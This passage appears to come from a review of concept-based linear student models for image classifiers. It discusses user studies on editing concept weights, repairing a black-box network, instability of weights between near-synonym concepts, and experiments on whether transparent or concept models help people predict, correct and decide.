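All 30 participants improved average accuracy, and eight improved it in every task. This is much better evidence than InFiConD's tuning study, which had no random control and let users watch the accuracy as they worked. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) cites a repeat of the experiment in which people's choices again beat random deletion. The residual path hardly mattered here, since the gain was 9.4 points with it and 9.9 without it.

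The results cover only the affected class, so they don't show whether the edits caused more mistakes on other classes. Deleting a positive weight also raises a class's score only on images where the concept's score is negative. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' concept scores can be negative, so the absence of a cat may lower the "keyboard" score for an image of a keyboard, and deleting the cat weight would undo that. InFiConD's concept scores are never negative, so deleting the "bookcase" weight could reduce false alarms for televisions, but without retraining it could never help the student detect a television it had missed.

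### Repairing the black box

Edits to a student leave its teacher unchanged. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Intervening in Black Box*, pass the edits back in four steps:

1. Find the classes that the black box most often confuses with one another on validation images.
2. Fit a linear student to the black box's outputs for those classes. The concepts are phrases from GPT-3.5, and CLIP scores them against image regions that the black box's activations pick out.
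3. Find the concepts that lower the score of the true class or raise the score of a wrongly predicted one, and set the most harmful weights to zero.
4. Train the black box briefly to match the edited student on the confused classes and its own original outputs on the others.

The linear student becomes the teacher in the last step. Accuracy rose in every reported test, with an average gain of about one percentage point for each of six networks. The largest gain was 2.64 points, from 80.92% to 83.56% on CIFAR-10.

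Some of the improvement did not come from choosing the right concepts. Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting weights at random before the last step, for two networks on three datasets. Accuracy still rose by an average of 0.30 points, compared with 0.72 for the full method. Part of the gain may come from the last step itself, which trains on validation images that weren't in the network's original training data. A run with no deletions would have shown how much this extra training contributed.

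The rule for choosing harmful concepts is also questionable, because part of it is based only on the student's mistakes. When a student mistakes a bicycle for a car, "wheel" adds most to the "car" score, so the rule would delete it before "road", even though wheels are good evidence for cars in most photographs.

The edits are automatic, so the experiment doesn't test whether people can repair a network. Thirty volunteers did rate the deleted concepts, and on average they agreed the concepts were cues for both the true class and the wrong one. This suggests the edits made sense to people.

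### Different weights, same predictions

Contributions, corrections and deletions can be calculated exactly for one set of weights, but other weights may fit the data equally well. Suppose a concept set includes both "sofa" and "couch", and the encoder always gives them the same score. The predictions for the class "sofa" then depend only on the sum of the two concepts' weights, so dividing the same total differently between them produces the same predictions.

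| Weights (sofa, couch) | Score when both concepts are 1 | Effect of correcting only "sofa" from 0 to 1 | Effect of deleting the "couch" weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | +2 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | +1 | −1 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | −2 |

As with "stripes" and "whiskers" earlier, the L1 penalty is the same for every set, so the optimiser's starting point or stopping time may decide which weights a reader sees. Someone given the last set would conclude that the concept "sofa" is irrelevant to sofas. Adding a small penalty on squared weights would make the answer unique by favouring (1, 1), whose squares total 2 instead of 4. The two weights sum to 2 in every row, so it is safer to interpret, correct or delete near-synonyms as a group.

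Even near-duplicate concepts can make the weights unstable. If two concepts have a correlation of 0.95, the variance of each weight in an ordinary least-squares fit is about ten times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. A second training sample could then give quite different weights but nearly the same predictions.

In a student with a softmax, only the differences between classes in a concept's weight affect the probabilities. Adding 10 to the weight of "wheel" for every class, for example, raises all the class scores equally and changes no probability. The last column of the first table is therefore more informative than the other two.

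The choice of images can also change the explanation. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) fitted linear models over human-labelled concepts to the outputs of one scene classifier, using two different collections of photographs. The top concepts for "hockey arena" were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with the first collection, but "plaything" and "road" with the second. "Dog" was a top concept for "corn field" only with the second collection, where dogs appeared in 12% of the photographs, compared with 0.5% in the first.

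A large weight doesn't show that a network can detect the concept well. In explanations from another linear method, the top five concepts for "bathroom" included "toilet" and "shower". Ramaswamy and colleagues found that all five were harder to detect from a network's activations than bathrooms were. A network that detects showers poorly probably doesn't rely on them to recognise bathrooms.

Finally, even a stable weight describes an association within the model and doesn't show that the concept causes the outcome in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that uses swelling to predict the severity of arthritis. Correcting the swelling score could make the prediction more accurate, but that wouldn't mean that reducing a patient's swelling would cure the arthritis.

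### Do people predict and correct a linear model better?

A transparent model should at least be easier to predict. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants. The model was linear, but it wasn't distilled from a teacher and didn't use concepts. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. Every version of the model made the same predictions for the ten ordinary apartments in the test.

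The table shows how far participants were from the model's prediction, on average, when they tried to guess it.

| | Weights visible | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | $132,000 | $206,000 |
| Eight features | $261,000 | $239,000 |

Seeing the model's weights helped people a great deal when there were two weights, but not at all when there were eight. It also didn't lead people to follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates.

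Seeing the model's weights even made people worse at catching a serious mistake it made. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it overpriced a 726-square-foot apartment with three of them. Participants who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than those who couldn't. The effect appeared again in a second experiment with lower prices, but not in a third, where people made their own estimate before seeing the model, or in a fourth when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra detail distracted people from the apartment. If so, an interface for a linear student should ask for the user's own judgement first.

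### How many concepts can people handle?

Ramaswamy and colleagues studied this in 2022 with 125 online participants and linear explanations they had fitted to a scene classifier's outputs. Participants marked which concepts they could see in a photograph, and the interface used these marks to calculate scores for four classes. The last column shows how often the highest-scoring class matched the classifier's prediction.

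| Explanation | Time per image | Concepts in the image that people found | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| 10 example images, no concepts | 11.6 seconds | not applicable | 60.0% |

(For the example images, participants chose the class themselves.) The study included only photographs that the formula would classify correctly if participants marked the concepts perfectly. The computer did the sums, so every error came from people missing concepts or marking ones that weren't there.

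When asked to trade simplicity against accuracy, 82% of participants preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% preferred 64. InFiConD's list of 584 concepts would be far too long by that standard, although a user can still examine the few that contribute most.

### Do people make better decisions?

The largest test of concept models as decision aids is *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026). In its two studies, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and 342 people tried to tell two species of sparrow apart. The model used six concepts and a linear final layer trained on true labels rather than a teacher's outputs. Each participant judged ten items without feedback, and the model was right on eight of them.

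Participants were randomly assigned to one of four levels of help.

| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

People clearly did better with concepts than with no support. But showing the label alone produced most of that improvement, and the further gain from concepts was not statistically significant in either study. The best evidence for concepts comes from emails that the model misclassified. People who saw fixed concepts got 68% of these right, against 55% for those who saw only the label.

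Users were more likely to change wrong concept values than correct ones. With sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the correct ones. With emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are more subjective, they changed 22% and 9%. Changing a concept was associated with higher accuracy on sparrows (88% against 79%) but with no difference on emails.

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them, accuracy on sparrows rose to 86%, just significantly better than with the label alone (p = 0.049). They conclude that interactive concepts can beat an opaque model's advice when the task is hard, the concepts are easy to see and people use them. However, excluding the inactive users undoes the random assignment, since those who remain may have been more careful. They acknowledge this, but reply that the same exclusion didn't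 help on emails. The researchers had also chosen sparrow photographs that clearly showed every relevant feature, which favoured the model.

Furby and colleagues tested concept corrections with 12 people trained in dermatology and 104 Blackjack players. Their models put a small non-linear network after the concepts. People's decisions agreed more with a concept model than with an ordinary network, but task accuracy didn't rise significantly, and some of the added trust was misplaced. Only 7 of the 12 dermatology participants and 23 of the 52 players who could correct concepts did so. Each group of players had only 13 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

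Editing weights therefore has the strongest experimental support. People chose the edits without seeing the results, and their choices beat random ones on new images. The evidence that corrections improve predictions comes mainly from simulations with perfect answers, but the gains with real users have been much smaller. Because of the student's linear form, a person can trace a prediction from concept scores to class, but the experiments found that this helps people anticipate the model only when it has very few weights.
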